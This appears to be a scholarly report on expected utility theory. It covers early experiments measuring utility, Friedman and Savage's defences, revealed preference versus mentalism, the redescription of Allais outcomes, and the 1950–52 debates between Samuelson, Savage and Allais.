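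The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. At each session they received a dollar to play with. The experimenters showed them a poker hand made of dice numbers, such as 6-6-4-3-1, together with a sum of money and the odds of winning. A subject could refuse the gamble or roll five dice. He won the sum shown, from 2.5 cents to $5.07, if he beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if he didn't. The chance of winning ranged from about 1 to 67 per cent.

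To find a subject's utilities, Mosteller and Nogee looked for gambles that left the subject indifferent. Indifference was hard to observe, since people either accept a gamble or decline it. They borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had studied how people compare the brightness of lights. They offered each gamble many times, and if a subject accepted it half the time, they counted the subject as indifferent.

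The rest is arithmetic. Give no change in money a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If a subject is indifferent to a gamble that wins a sum M with probability p, then

p × u(M) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p

When the chance of winning is one in three, the sum that makes a subject indifferent therefore has a utility of 2. For a person whose utility is proportional to money, that sum is 10 cents. It would be larger for a cautious subject and smaller for a bold one. Mosteller and Nogee repeated this at seven different odds and joined the seven resulting points into a curve.

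They could draw a curve for every subject except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave, while the guardsmen's tended to be convex.

In the second part, they used each curve to predict new choices. Each new gamble displayed two hands and paid one sum for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both. Mosteller and Nogee wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". They concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think people maximise expected utility.

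Friedman and Savage thought the result justified "mild optimism". Allais and other critics replied that it was inconclusive, or that it could hardly be extended to more realistic decisions. Both reactions seem fair. The experiment used real money and, as Friedman's method requires, predicted choices that had not been used to draw the curves. But it had only fifteen subjects and stakes of a few cents, and its predictions were right only in their general direction.

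Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference also points to a problem. As they said themselves, subjects who accept a gamble on some occasions and refuse it on others do not have the fixed preferences that the axioms describe. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, then found that people who bet don't take stated probabilities at face value. If a subject treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were 3 per cent, an experimenter who puts 0.01 into the formula gets the wrong utility. The experimenter can't work out the utility without an independent way to find out how the subject weighs probabilities, because both are unknown.

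### From appealing axioms to behaviour

Direct evidence was thus scarce when Friedman and Savage returned to the subject in *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility* (1952). They added an argument from what they called indirect evidence, which is evidence about behaviour other than that which the theory is mainly meant to predict. They drew this evidence mainly from the plausibility of the axioms.

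Friedman left room for this in his 1953 essay, even though he told economists there not to judge a theory by its assumptions. Assumptions can themselves be predictions about another class of phenomena, or can suggest such predictions. If those predictions hold, they lend the theory some support, and how much depends on how closely the two classes are related.

The 1952 article gives two versions of the argument. In the first, the axioms call to mind many implications that anyone can check by casual observation, which has repeatedly failed to contradict them. Starmer doubts that casual observers have had much chance to find a contradiction. An axiom such as transitivity rules out combinations of choices, not any single choice. To see it fail, an observer has to catch the same person choosing between A and B, B and C, and A and C before that person's tastes change. Independence is even harder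 to check, because the test requires two pairs of gambles related in exactly the right way, like Allais's four, and people rarely face such pairs in everyday life.

"Casual observation" may include imagining what one would do, but these imagined choices are not independent evidence, because someone who has just accepted a principle will tend to imagine following it.

The second version is more direct. Friedman and Savage try to persuade the reader that each axiom is a principle that he would not deliberately violate. They then say that this gives "some reason for supposing" that people tend to avoid flagrant violations. Starmer sets out the step like this:

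- P1: The agent accepts the axiom as a principle that they would not deliberately violate.
- P2: The agent probably behaves in accordance with the axiom.

P1 is about a person's judgement of a principle and P2 is about behaviour, so P2 does not follow without something to connect them, such as:

- P3: Agents rarely act against principles that they believe they would not deliberately violate.

P3 is an empirical claim, so it needs its own evidence. In this report's terms, it is a bridge premise, because it lets us infer what people will do from what seems rational.

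Savage is a counterexample to any strict version of P3. He accepted the sure-thing principle and was an expert on it, yet he picked Gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw them. He violated the principle unintentionally, because he had not noticed that it applied. The lung cancer experiment is another counterexample, since the wording changed many people's choices although few people think it should.

Something like P3 also holds in some cases. Daniel Friedman and colleagues, severe critics of the theory, report that nearly everyone respects stochastic dominance when it is easy to see which option is dominated. People seem to follow a principle when they can easily see that it applies. This fits the 1952 article, which cautiously referred only to flagrant violations. But it doesn't help much with independence, because the violation in the Allais choices is hard to see until someone lays out the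 ticket table.

P3 would follow from a psychological theory on which people typically decide by consulting the principles they accept. Starmer gives two reasons why such a theory would not help Friedman and Savage. First, they would be defending expected utility theory by its account of mental processes, which the "as if" method was supposed to make unnecessary. Second, the theories of mental processes that psychologists have developed mostly suggest that people do not decide this way. In one of them, by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, people switch between rules of thumb depending on how much effort each takes and how accurate it is. Someone who compares two flats by rent and two others by distance from work may be making sensible use of limited time, but there is no reason to expect all those choices to fit a single utility function.

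### Market selection

The other way to support the premise is to argue that markets weed out people who violate the axioms. This suits the "as if" method better, because it requires no theory of the mind. Friedman made such an argument about firms in the 1953 essay. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance. If those prices come close to maximising its returns, it prospers and expands. Otherwise it loses money and eventually closes. Economists can therefore predict that the surviving firms will behave as if they were maximising. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had likewise compared the economy to natural selection, but he did so in order to drop the assumption that firms maximise profits.

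Even among firms, those that maximise profit can fail while others survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* analyses a model in which an entrepreneur raises money for a risky business by promising dividends. An entrepreneur who maximises the expected sum of dividends, with later ones counting for less, is certain to fail eventually. This policy pays out any reserves above some limit, and a run of losses will in the end use up what remains. Many other policies also attract investors, and they give the firm a chance of surviving forever. The firms that survive in the long run in this model are therefore not maximisers.

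The argument applies to expected utility only if violating the theory leaves people worse off, and money pumps seem to be one way this could happen. If traders could charge people with cyclic preferences $20 for each step round the cycle, someone would be making a living from it. We don't see this happening, so perhaps few people have such preferences.

This inference wrongly assumes that only people who satisfy the axioms are safe from money pumps. Starmer cites a result by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in *On Money Pumps* (2001), that an agent's preferences can satisfy few, if any, of the standard axioms and still be immune. For example, someone who always prefers whatever they already have will refuse to swap a mug for a pen when they hold the mug, and refuse the reverse swap when they hold the pen. No single ranking of mug and pen fits both refusals, but nobody can pump money out of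 this person because they won't trade. The absence of money pumps is therefore compatible with widespread violations of the axioms.

A firm that loses money for long enough goes out of business, but someone who wastes $10 a week on lottery tickets keeps earning a salary and buying more tickets.

Markets might still change behaviour by teaching people rather than by removing them, and there is some evidence for this. People often ask much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a gap too large for standard preference theory to explain. Starmer reports that the gap tends to shrink when people take part repeatedly in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody can gain in such an auction by bidding more or less than the object is worth to them. Sellers who ask too much, as they might when haggling, miss sales they would have liked to make,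 and seem to learn from it. An experiment that Starmer ran with Graham Loomes and Sugden gave this explanation some support.

These results make it reasonable to expect fewer anomalies among people who make the same kind of trade many times and quickly see what their mistakes cost. They do not concern the independence axiom or decisions that people make once or twice in their lives, such as choosing a pension or a cancer treatment.

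Starmer thinks that economists have continued to rely on P3 without stating it. One example is prospect theory, the rival to expected utility that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Their formula replaces each probability with a weight, which accommodates the Allais choices but also implies that people will sometimes choose a dominated option. To prevent this, Kahneman and Tversky added a preliminary step in which people discard any dominated option they notice. That step implies that some people will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the economist John Quiggin called an "undesirable result". Such cycles are undesirable in a theory of rational choice, but prospect theory was meant to describe behaviour, and Starmer found cycles of this kind when he tested for them.

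### Are behavioural models "as if" models too?

Economists who turned to psychology often presented their models as more realistic than expected utility. The economist Nathan Berg and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed this in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010). Taken literally, prospect theory requires more calculation than expected utility does. People have to classify each outcome as a gain or a loss, attach a value to it, convert its probability into a weight, multiply the two and add up the results. Berg and Gigerenzer argued that such models fit the data better by adding parameters to the expected utility formula, with no evidence that anybody goes through these steps. They wanted economists to study the simple rules of thumb that people actually use.

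In his reply, *Behavioral and Heuristic Models Are As-If Models Too*, Moscati argues that many rule-of-thumb models also describe mental operations too demanding for real people to carry out, consciously or not. He concludes that they are all "as if" models, and that there is nothing wrong with that.

Berg and Gigerenzer's criticism still holds against anyone who recommends prospect theory *because* it is realistic. But if Moscati is right, realism doesn't give Berg and Gigerenzer's preferred models an advantage either, and we have to compare the models by how well they predict. Knowing the real process would still help economists explain where a formula fails. Friedman could explain why the falling-body formula fails for feathers because physicists had a more general theory that included air resistance. Without an equivalent theory of choice, economists have to discover the limits of each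 formula case by case.

### The record of prediction

*Risky Curves* judges expected utility by Milton Friedman's test and finds that it fails. Daniel Friedman and colleagues accept the mathematics and agree that the theory would give good advice in a sufficiently simple world, but they deny that it helps to predict what people do. A researcher can nearly always find a utility curve that fits a set of choices after the event, but that curve predicts the same person's choices in another setting poorly, because measured risk aversion changes with the method of measurement. *Risky Curves* rates the theory's power to predict choices outside the original data as "poor-to-nonexistent" and finds little sign that it has helped to explain insurance, gambling or stock markets.

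They are equally critical of prospect theory, which by their count has at least six adjustable parameters. More parameters always allow a closer fit to old data, so statisticians subtract a penalty for each one. After the penalty, these critics say, the best predictor is often a version of expected utility with a single parameter, or the average payoff in money with no parameters at all.

This last finding counts more against the curve than against the weighted average, because ranking gambles by their average payoff is the special case of expected utility in which the curve is a straight line. Much of the evidence also comes from laboratories, where the stakes are usually small, and over small sums any smooth curve is almost straight. But Milton Friedman and Savage used the curve to explain insurance and lotteries. If nobody can measure it in one setting and use it in another, their explanation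 has little predictive content.

Milton Friedman held that criticism of a theory is largely beside the point unless another theory predicts better over as wide a range, and Daniel Friedman and his co-authors admit that they know of no complete replacement. They compare the utility curve to phlogiston, the invisible fluid that chemists used to explain burning, despite decades of failure, until Lavoisier offered something better. They suggest that, in the meantime, economists look first at the opportunities people face, which are easier to observe than preferences. For example, the owner of a company close to bankruptcy keeps the gains from a risky project and leaves most of the losses to the creditors, and so has a reason to gamble whatever the shape of their utility curve.

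## Revealed preference and what utility refers to

Comparing the utility curve to phlogiston makes sense only if economists use the curve to describe something in the world, and many of them say that they don't. By "preference" and "utility" they mean a summary of what a person chooses, or would choose given the chance. Most philosophers who write about decision theory take the same words to refer to states of mind that cause choices. The summary reading goes by the name of behaviourism and the state-of-mind reading by that of mentalism. (Behavioural economists, confusingly, are seldom behaviourists, since they want to put more psychology into economics.)

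### Preference as a summary of choice

Paul Samuelson began the behaviourist tradition in 1938 with a theory of consumer demand that did not use utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), the main motive was probably economists' belief that utility could not be measured, which seemed to leave demand theory without a sound basis. Samuelson instead used a condition that purchases themselves can satisfy or violate, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y, they must never buy y when they could have afforded x.

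Suppose a loaf costs £1 and a pint of milk £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two loaves and four pints. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £10 on four loaves and two pints. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only £8, so the shopper has violated the axiom. Anyone can establish this from the receipts, without asking the shopper what they prefer.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition on longer chains of purchases to Samuelson's theory, and showed that it then had the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had wanted to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite set of purchases. Economists had returned to utility, but as something they calculate from behaviour. They now use such functions to predict choices in situations they haven't observed.

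The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give the most radical modern defence of this tradition in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: that only evidence about choices can test an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that economists should represent behaviour, ideally as the maximisation of something. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's statement that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous.

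If a theory is only about purchases, a brain scan that finds nothing resembling a utility function does not refute it. A critical post on Econlib (2006) grants that findings in one field can't contradict a field with a different subject, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Dietrich and List agree that brain science should not replace decision theory, but they think Gul and Pesendorfer have confused the brain with the mind. We can explain why someone walked to a café by their mental states, a wish for coffee and a belief that the café had some, without mentioning neurons.

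Dietrich and List also separate a claim about evidence from a claim about what exists. An economist may decide to use only choices as evidence, perhaps to distinguish economics from psychology, but it doesn't follow that preferences are nothing but choices. Archaeologists work from pots and broken tools, but their theories are about the people who used them. Limiting the evidence to choices may not even match what economists do. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses other evidence, because no choice procedure could reveal all of its content.

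### Preference as a cause of choice

The philosopher Daniel Hausman wants economists to stop talking about revealed preference altogether. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000), he complains that its defenders have mistaken a reasonable demand, that economic theories should be testable, for a demand that economists never refer to subjective states. His case for mentalism, which he developed in later work, runs roughly as follows:

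- Economists explain a choice by the agent's preferences together with the agent's beliefs and the available options.
- The same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ, and different combinations of preference and belief can lead to the same choice.
- So a preference is not a choice or a pattern of choices, and nobody can infer it from choices without assuming something about beliefs.
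- If preferences, beliefs and options together settle what the agent does, then preferences must take in everything else that bears on the choice, including moral commitments.

Hausman concludes that preferences are "total comparative evaluations", which rank alternatives by everything that matters to the agent. Critics such as Erik Angner reply that economists show little sign of treating preferences as such demanding judgements. Hausman answers that "total" contrasts with "partial", not with "ill-considered", so a total ranking can rest on a whim.

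Beck illustrates the role of belief with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful is likely to be wrong about what she will eat next. Game theory raises a further difficulty because players need preferences over outcomes they can't choose. A firm deciding whether to enter a market has to consider how bad a price war would be, though only its rival can start one.

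Thoma herself defends the behavioural reading. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that economists must describe the options as the agent sees them, so that Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado cream". She argues that this limited mentalism is compatible with treating preference as behaviour, and that economists gain by leaving the mental process unspecified, because they avoid controversial psychology and their theory applies however people reach their decisions. Beck responds that mentalists can leave the process unspecified too, if they identify a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. Thoma's concession is still large, because a choice described by what Sam thought she was eating is no longer bare behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer could not accept it without giving up part of their programme.

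Behaviourists also have trouble using preferences to explain choices. If preferring the falafel just is choosing it, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that economists can explain choices by unification, which means bringing many separate choices under one pattern, without giving causes. This is a reasonable account of how a utility function can explain a year of purchases, but it helps less in predicting what Sam will do once she has read the label.

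Dietrich and List reach mentalism by a different route, from the way scientists treat things they can't observe. Their argument has three premises:

- Our best theories of economic decisions are committed to things that play the role of preferences and beliefs, in the sense that the theories could not be true without them.
- In any normal science, we provisionally accept that whatever our best theories are committed to is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
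- Economics is a normal science.

We should therefore provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real, as we do with electrons. Dietrich and List add that both are mental because of their roles. Preferences move an agent to act, and beliefs represent the world to the agent. Playing such a role is at least a sign of being a mental state.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as well supported as the theories it starts from. Moscati points out that economists disagree about which theory is best. Researchers in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer model decisions as the application of simple rules, and their models contain no preferences. The predictive failures that *Risky Curves* reports for expected utility theory are an independent reason to doubt that people have a stable utility curve, though not to doubt that they have preferences and beliefs. Even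 if the theory predicted perfectly, the zero and unit of its utility scale would be arbitrary. A mentalist can therefore believe that preferences exist and regard utility numbers as only a way of describing them.

### What each reading does to prediction and advice

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) defines mentalists as those who regard probabilities and utilities as psychologically real, and behaviourists as those who regard them as mere representations of an agent's preferences. He argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing behaviour, but that the behaviourist reading is indispensable when the aim is normative.

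For descriptive purposes, a utility function that only summarises past choices predicts well for as long as the pattern lasts, which is all that the "as if" method requires. But if a newspaper reports that milk is contaminated, an economist who treats preferences and beliefs as separate causes can predict that a shopper will stop buying it and will start again when the scare is over. The shopper's receipts alone don't contain the information needed for that prediction. This better explanation requires evidence about what people believe and want, such as their own reports, as well as evidence about what they choose.

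The normative half is more surprising, because advice seems to require that the person being advised has real aims. One argument for it starts from Mongin's point that the utilities in the representation theorem need not measure how strongly a person wants anything. The axioms therefore give nobody a reason to maximise the average strength of their desires.

Suppose a psychologist could measure how much someone wants things, and found 0 for a week at home, 36 for a week in Oslo and 100 for a week in Rome. The person can have Oslo for certain or toss a coin between Rome and home. The toss has the higher average desire, 50 against 36. But this person ranks lotteries by the average square root of these numbers, which is 5 for the toss and 6 for Oslo, so they choose Oslo. The choice violates no axiom, because it maximises expected utility with utilities of 0, 6 and 10. An adviser who recommends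 the toss needs a further argument for averaging desires, much as Bernoulli needed one against critics who thought the spread should count.

If the norm rests on the axioms, its utilities only represent preferences, so "maximise expected utility" can't guide anyone directly. The traveller's utilities of 0, 6 and 10 come from how they already rank lotteries, and can't tell them how to rank those lotteries. The norm then requires only consistency. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* sets out the objection that this is too weak, because it can't restrict choice in novel situations. Someone choosing a cancer treatment for the first time may have made no earlier choices that bear on it, so either treatment is consistent with their past choices. And if preference simply is choice, no single choice can be a mistake, since whatever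 the person picked is what they preferred.

Consistency still has some value as advice. Someone who is sure about picking Gamble 1 learns from the independence axiom that they should also pick Gamble 3. A decision analyst reasons the same way on a larger scale when building up a client's utilities from easy comparisons. But this helps the client only if those comparisons express something the client cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring A to B as, roughly, taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy, an attitude a person can have before choosing. Advisers need preferences of this kind, even if they agree with Okasha about the numbers.

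### When two outcomes count as the same

To check whether choices are consistent, one must first decide which outcomes count as the same. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021), Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her preference has reversed if the options are described only as "coffee" and "tea", but her choices are consistent if the descriptions include whether she has an important meeting that day.

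Few people would object to mentioning the meeting. The Allais choices invite the same treatment. A person who picks Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing when they could have had $500,000 for certain, and they may feel much worse about it than someone who never had such an offer. We can count this as a different outcome:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
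| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing, after passing up a sure $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Gambles 2 and 4 no longer match on tickets 1 to 11, so the sure-thing principle does not connect the two choices. The contradiction in the utilities disappears as well. Write R for the new outcome. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 now means

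0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u(R)

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 still means

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000)

Both can hold if R is sufficiently worse than plain nothing. For example, let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, $2.5 million a utility of 1.12, and R a utility of −0.5. Then

EU(Gamble 1) = 1

EU(Gamble 2) = 0.10 × 1.12 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.997

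EU(Gamble 3) = 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

EU(Gamble 4) = 0.10 × 1.12 = 0.112

Someone with these utilities picks 1 and 4 and maximises expected utility both times.

However, this method can reconcile any choices with the theory. We could label every outcome with the gamble it came from, so that "$500,000 from Gamble 1" differs from "$500,000 from Gamble 3". No two gambles would then share an outcome, and some set of utilities would fit any pair of choices. The job candidate with cyclic preferences could say that contract A offered against B is a different outcome from contract A offered against C. A theory that fits every pattern of choice cannot be used to predict choices or to criticise them, so both uses need some limit on how finely we may describe outcomes.

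Choices alone can't supply that limit. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. The extra apple seems to reverse the guest's preference, which violates the weak axiom, but the guest is consistently following a norm against taking the last apple. Sen's *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (published online in 2012) includes independence and the sure-thing principle among the conditions that need an outside reference.

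Sen gives a second example in which the menu carries information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest expects tea at that house to be like.

Bossert and Suzumura show that consistency can be tested once someone has specified the norm. They represent a norm as a list of options that a person may not take from particular menus, and require only that the chosen option be at least as good as every permitted one. If good manners forbid taking the last apple, a guest who takes nothing doesn't reveal a preference for nothing over the apple. This preserves the mathematics of revealed preference, but Sen's main point still holds, because the list comes from outside the choices. The list must also be written before the choices are observed, because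 an observer who wrote it afterwards could forbid whatever the guest had left in the basket, and any choices would then pass the test.

Other kinds of evidence can help decide between descriptions. Dietrich and List discuss a similar guest and note that politeness, a wish for approval and a taste for apples in particular settings could all produce the same choices at dinner. But these explanations may predict different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a guest who is only being polite will take the last apple when eating alone.

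In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that, when the theory is used as a standard of rational choice, two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could climb. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's view, Maurice may draw this distinction only if the supposed cowardice justifies preferring one to the other.

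This rule protects the sure-thing principle in the Allais gambles whatever we think of regret. If it is reasonable to mind having passed up a sure fortune, R is a separate outcome and picking 1 and 4 does not violate the principle. If it isn't, the outcomes are the same and the person has made a mistake. But economists usually present expected utility as a standard that takes people's aims as given, and Broome's rule requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Two people who accept every axiom could therefore disagree about whether someone who picks 1 and 4 has violated one.

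Broome's limit is also the wrong one for prediction, since people respond to differences that don't justify a preference, such as whether a doctor describes a treatment by how many patients survive or by how many die. To predict choices, we need to establish which distinctions people draw before we see those choices. The regret explanation then becomes testable. Suppose someone is indifferent between a 20 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Neither option offers a sure prize, so regret at passing one up can't affect the comparison, and $2.5 million must have a utility of 2. For this person to pick Gamble 1, the utility of R would have to be below −9, which means the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as gaining $500,000 is good. If the same person often passes up sure sums and is little bothered by losing, regret is not a believable explanation.

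Mongin and Baccelli object to the redescription even when it adds only regret or disappointment. They argue that the rewritten theory is consistent with the Allais choices but doesn't explain them, because it no longer connects one choice with the other. This is slightly too strong, because someone who picks Gambles 2 and 3 still violates the theory if passing up a sure prize can make winning nothing worse but never better. Their complaint that the redescription is selective is stronger. If disappointment matters, it should also matter to someone who wins $500,000 in Gamble 2 after hoping for $2.5 million, and to the losers in Gambles 3 and 4.

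They also treat Gambles 2 and 4 as mixtures, each with an 11 per cent chance of going on to a second draw for $2.5 million. Anyone who loses the second draw misses the same $2.5 million in both gambles, so it is hard to see why losing should be more disappointing in Gamble 2. The ticket table raises a similar doubt about regret. Someone who picks Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 misses the $500,000 that Gamble 3 would have paid, and someone who draws ticket 1 with Gamble 2 has lost the same amount by their choice. Mongin and Baccelli think that such feelings belong in the way people evaluate outcomes, not in the outcomes themselves. In the 1980s David Bell, and Graham Loomes with Robert Sugden, built theories of regret and disappointment this way, which required changing the expected utility formula.

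## Expected utility as a standard of rationality, and Allais's objection

Regret theorists changed the formula to fit people who pick Gambles 1 and 4. An economist can instead keep the formula and say that a rational person would not pick both. That answer needs an argument for independence that doesn't rely on how people behave. Economists developed such an argument between 1950 and 1952, first in private letters and then at a conference in Paris, where Allais attacked it.

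### The letters of 1950

Paul Samuelson, the founder of revealed preference theory, at first opposed expected utility. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) reports that he wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, then discussed the theory in letters with Savage, Friedman and Marschak until September.

HET Website's *The Early Debates* reports that Samuelson, and later the economist William Baumol, condemned the theory partly because its utility numbers are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen. This looked like a return to the measurable utility that economists had learned to do without.

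Samuelson also saw no reason why a rational person should rank lotteries by a weighted average. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's research, says that he regarded the formula as a convenient approximation, like the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. He thought the curve Friedman and Savage used to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets was ridiculous, and said there was as much to learn about gambling "from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

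Independence was still a new idea. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) credits Marschak, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Norman Dalkey with recognising its importance in the late 1940s, and Marschak and Nash first published it in 1950. But Wakker points out in *Elucidation that Samuelson (1940) was the first to write an independence/separability type condition* that Samuelson had already used a similar condition for ordinary goods. For goods, the condition means that the rate at which someone would trade one good for another does not depend on how much they have of a third. This is often false. For example, how many biscuits a person would give up for a cup of coffee may depend on whether there is milk in the fridge. Anyone who knew this had good reason to ask why the condition should hold for lottery prizes.

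A sentence in one of Savage's letters finally persuaded him. Savage wrote that if the consequence of action I is never preferred to that of action II, and in some possible event the consequence of II is preferred, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I".

How much this proves depends on what may count as a consequence. If consequences are final prizes, the sentence is a simple dominance condition, and the Allais choices don't violate it. Gamble 2 pays more than Gamble 1 on tickets 2 to 11 and less on ticket 1. The same is true of Gamble 4 compared with Gamble 3, so neither gamble dominates the other in either pair.

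If a consequence may itself be a lottery, the sentence leads to independence. Suppose someone prefers $500,000 to L, the lottery that pays $2.5 million with probability 10/11, and is offered two options. Both pay nothing unless an event with an 11 per cent chance occurs. If it occurs, one option gives $500,000 and the other gives L. The first option is better if the event occurs and no worse if it doesn't, so a sane person with this preference takes it. By the reduction of compound lotteries, this is the same as choosing Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

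Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, instead attribute Samuelson's conversion to Savage's use of a Dutch book argument, which shows that people who break a rule expose themselves to serious losses. Dominance seems more likely, because the sentence from the letter doesn't mention bets or losses, and Moscati worked from the correspondence.

Moscati finds that the exchange also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting the theory. In 1948 he and Friedman had defended it on the grounds that it fit how people insure and gamble. In 1952 they wrote that the intuitive appeal of independence was "unique among maxims for wise action". They still used this appeal to support a prediction, but it can also support a normative claim without any premise about how people behave.

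### Samuelson's argument and Allais's reply

Samuelson came to Paris in 1952 with an axiom system that made independence explicit, and with an argument for it. He repeated the argument that October in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson, 1952). With a coin toss as the source of chance, it goes like this:

1. A person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q.
2. The person now has two options, each settled by the same toss. Heads gives p under the first option and q under the second. Tails gives a third lottery, r, under both.
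3. If the coin lands tails, the person gets r either way, so tails gives no reason to prefer either option.
4. The choice therefore depends only on what heads gives, which is p or q.
5. So the person should find the first option at least as good as the second.

An event with any other probability could replace the coin. Nobody ever gets both r and p, so the argument also answers the worry about coffee and milk, much as Marschak answered it with the car and the country house.

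Mongin reports that Allais was the only participant to notice that this argument involves time. It applies the preference a person would have after the toss, when r is no longer possible, to the choice made before the toss, when r is still possible. Allais objected that reasoning from after the event "eliminates an essential component", which is how the chances combine.

His gambles show what he meant. In Gamble 1, tickets 1 to 11 pay $500,000 and so do the other 89, so the prize is certain. In Gamble 3, only tickets 1 to 11 pay. Someone who draws one of those 11 tickets gets $500,000 in either gamble, but before the draw only Gamble 1 is free of risk.

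Allais was therefore rejecting the step from premise 3 to premise 4. The outcome on tails is not itself a reason to choose either option, but it could still affect how much it matters to have p rather than q on heads. Someone who puts a special value on certainty thinks that it does. Samuelson's argument makes independence look natural, but gives this person no further reason to accept independence.

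A drawback of Allais's reply is that someone who values certainty may abandon their own plan. Suppose such a person chooses between Gambles 3 and 4 in two stages. The first stage is a draw with an 89 per cent chance of ending with nothing. Anyone who gets past it chooses between $500,000 and L. Before the draw, the person plans to take L, because that amounts to Gamble 4, which they prefer to Gamble 3. But after the draw, $500,000 is available for sure, and they will presumably want to take it, which amounts to choosing Gamble 3.

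Defenders of expected utility have used cases like this to derive the independence axiom from principles about decisions over time. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina replied that not all of those principles are sound. He argued that a risk someone has already run can still matter after it is over, so the person in the example can stick to L without being inconsistent. Mongin thinks it takes "some generosity" to find this reply in what Allais wrote.

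Mongin also finds a hidden assumption in Samuelson's argument. The coin gives p and q on the same side, but an axiom about lotteries mentions only probabilities, and there are other ways to produce those. Draw one ball from an urn of ten:

| | Balls 1–4 | Ball 5 | Ball 6 | Balls 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | p | r | p | r |
| Second option | q | q | r | r |

The first option still gives p or r with equal chances, and the second still gives q or r with equal chances. But someone who draws ball 5 gets r under the first option and q under the second, so it's no longer true that whoever gets r would have got it under either option.

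Samuelson could answer that he was free to use the coin, because only the probabilities matter and the urn has the same ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes this, but a critic need not. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the whole debate about independence can shift to this assumption and to transitivity. Someone could agree to ignore any event in which two options give the same outcome, and still make the Allais choices when the gambles are stated only as probabilities. That person would have to give up either transitivity or the assumption that only probabilities matter.

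### The Paris conference

The conference ran from 12 to 17 May 1952. Allais organised it with the statistician Georges Darmois, according to an article by Bertrand Munier quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Nearly all the Americans there defended expected utility, and Allais began calling its defenders the American school, although the Italian Bruno de Finetti was on their side and the Norwegian Ragnar Frisch leaned towards it. Their opponents were essentially Allais and two other Frenchmen, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, all three of whom had trained as economic engineers.

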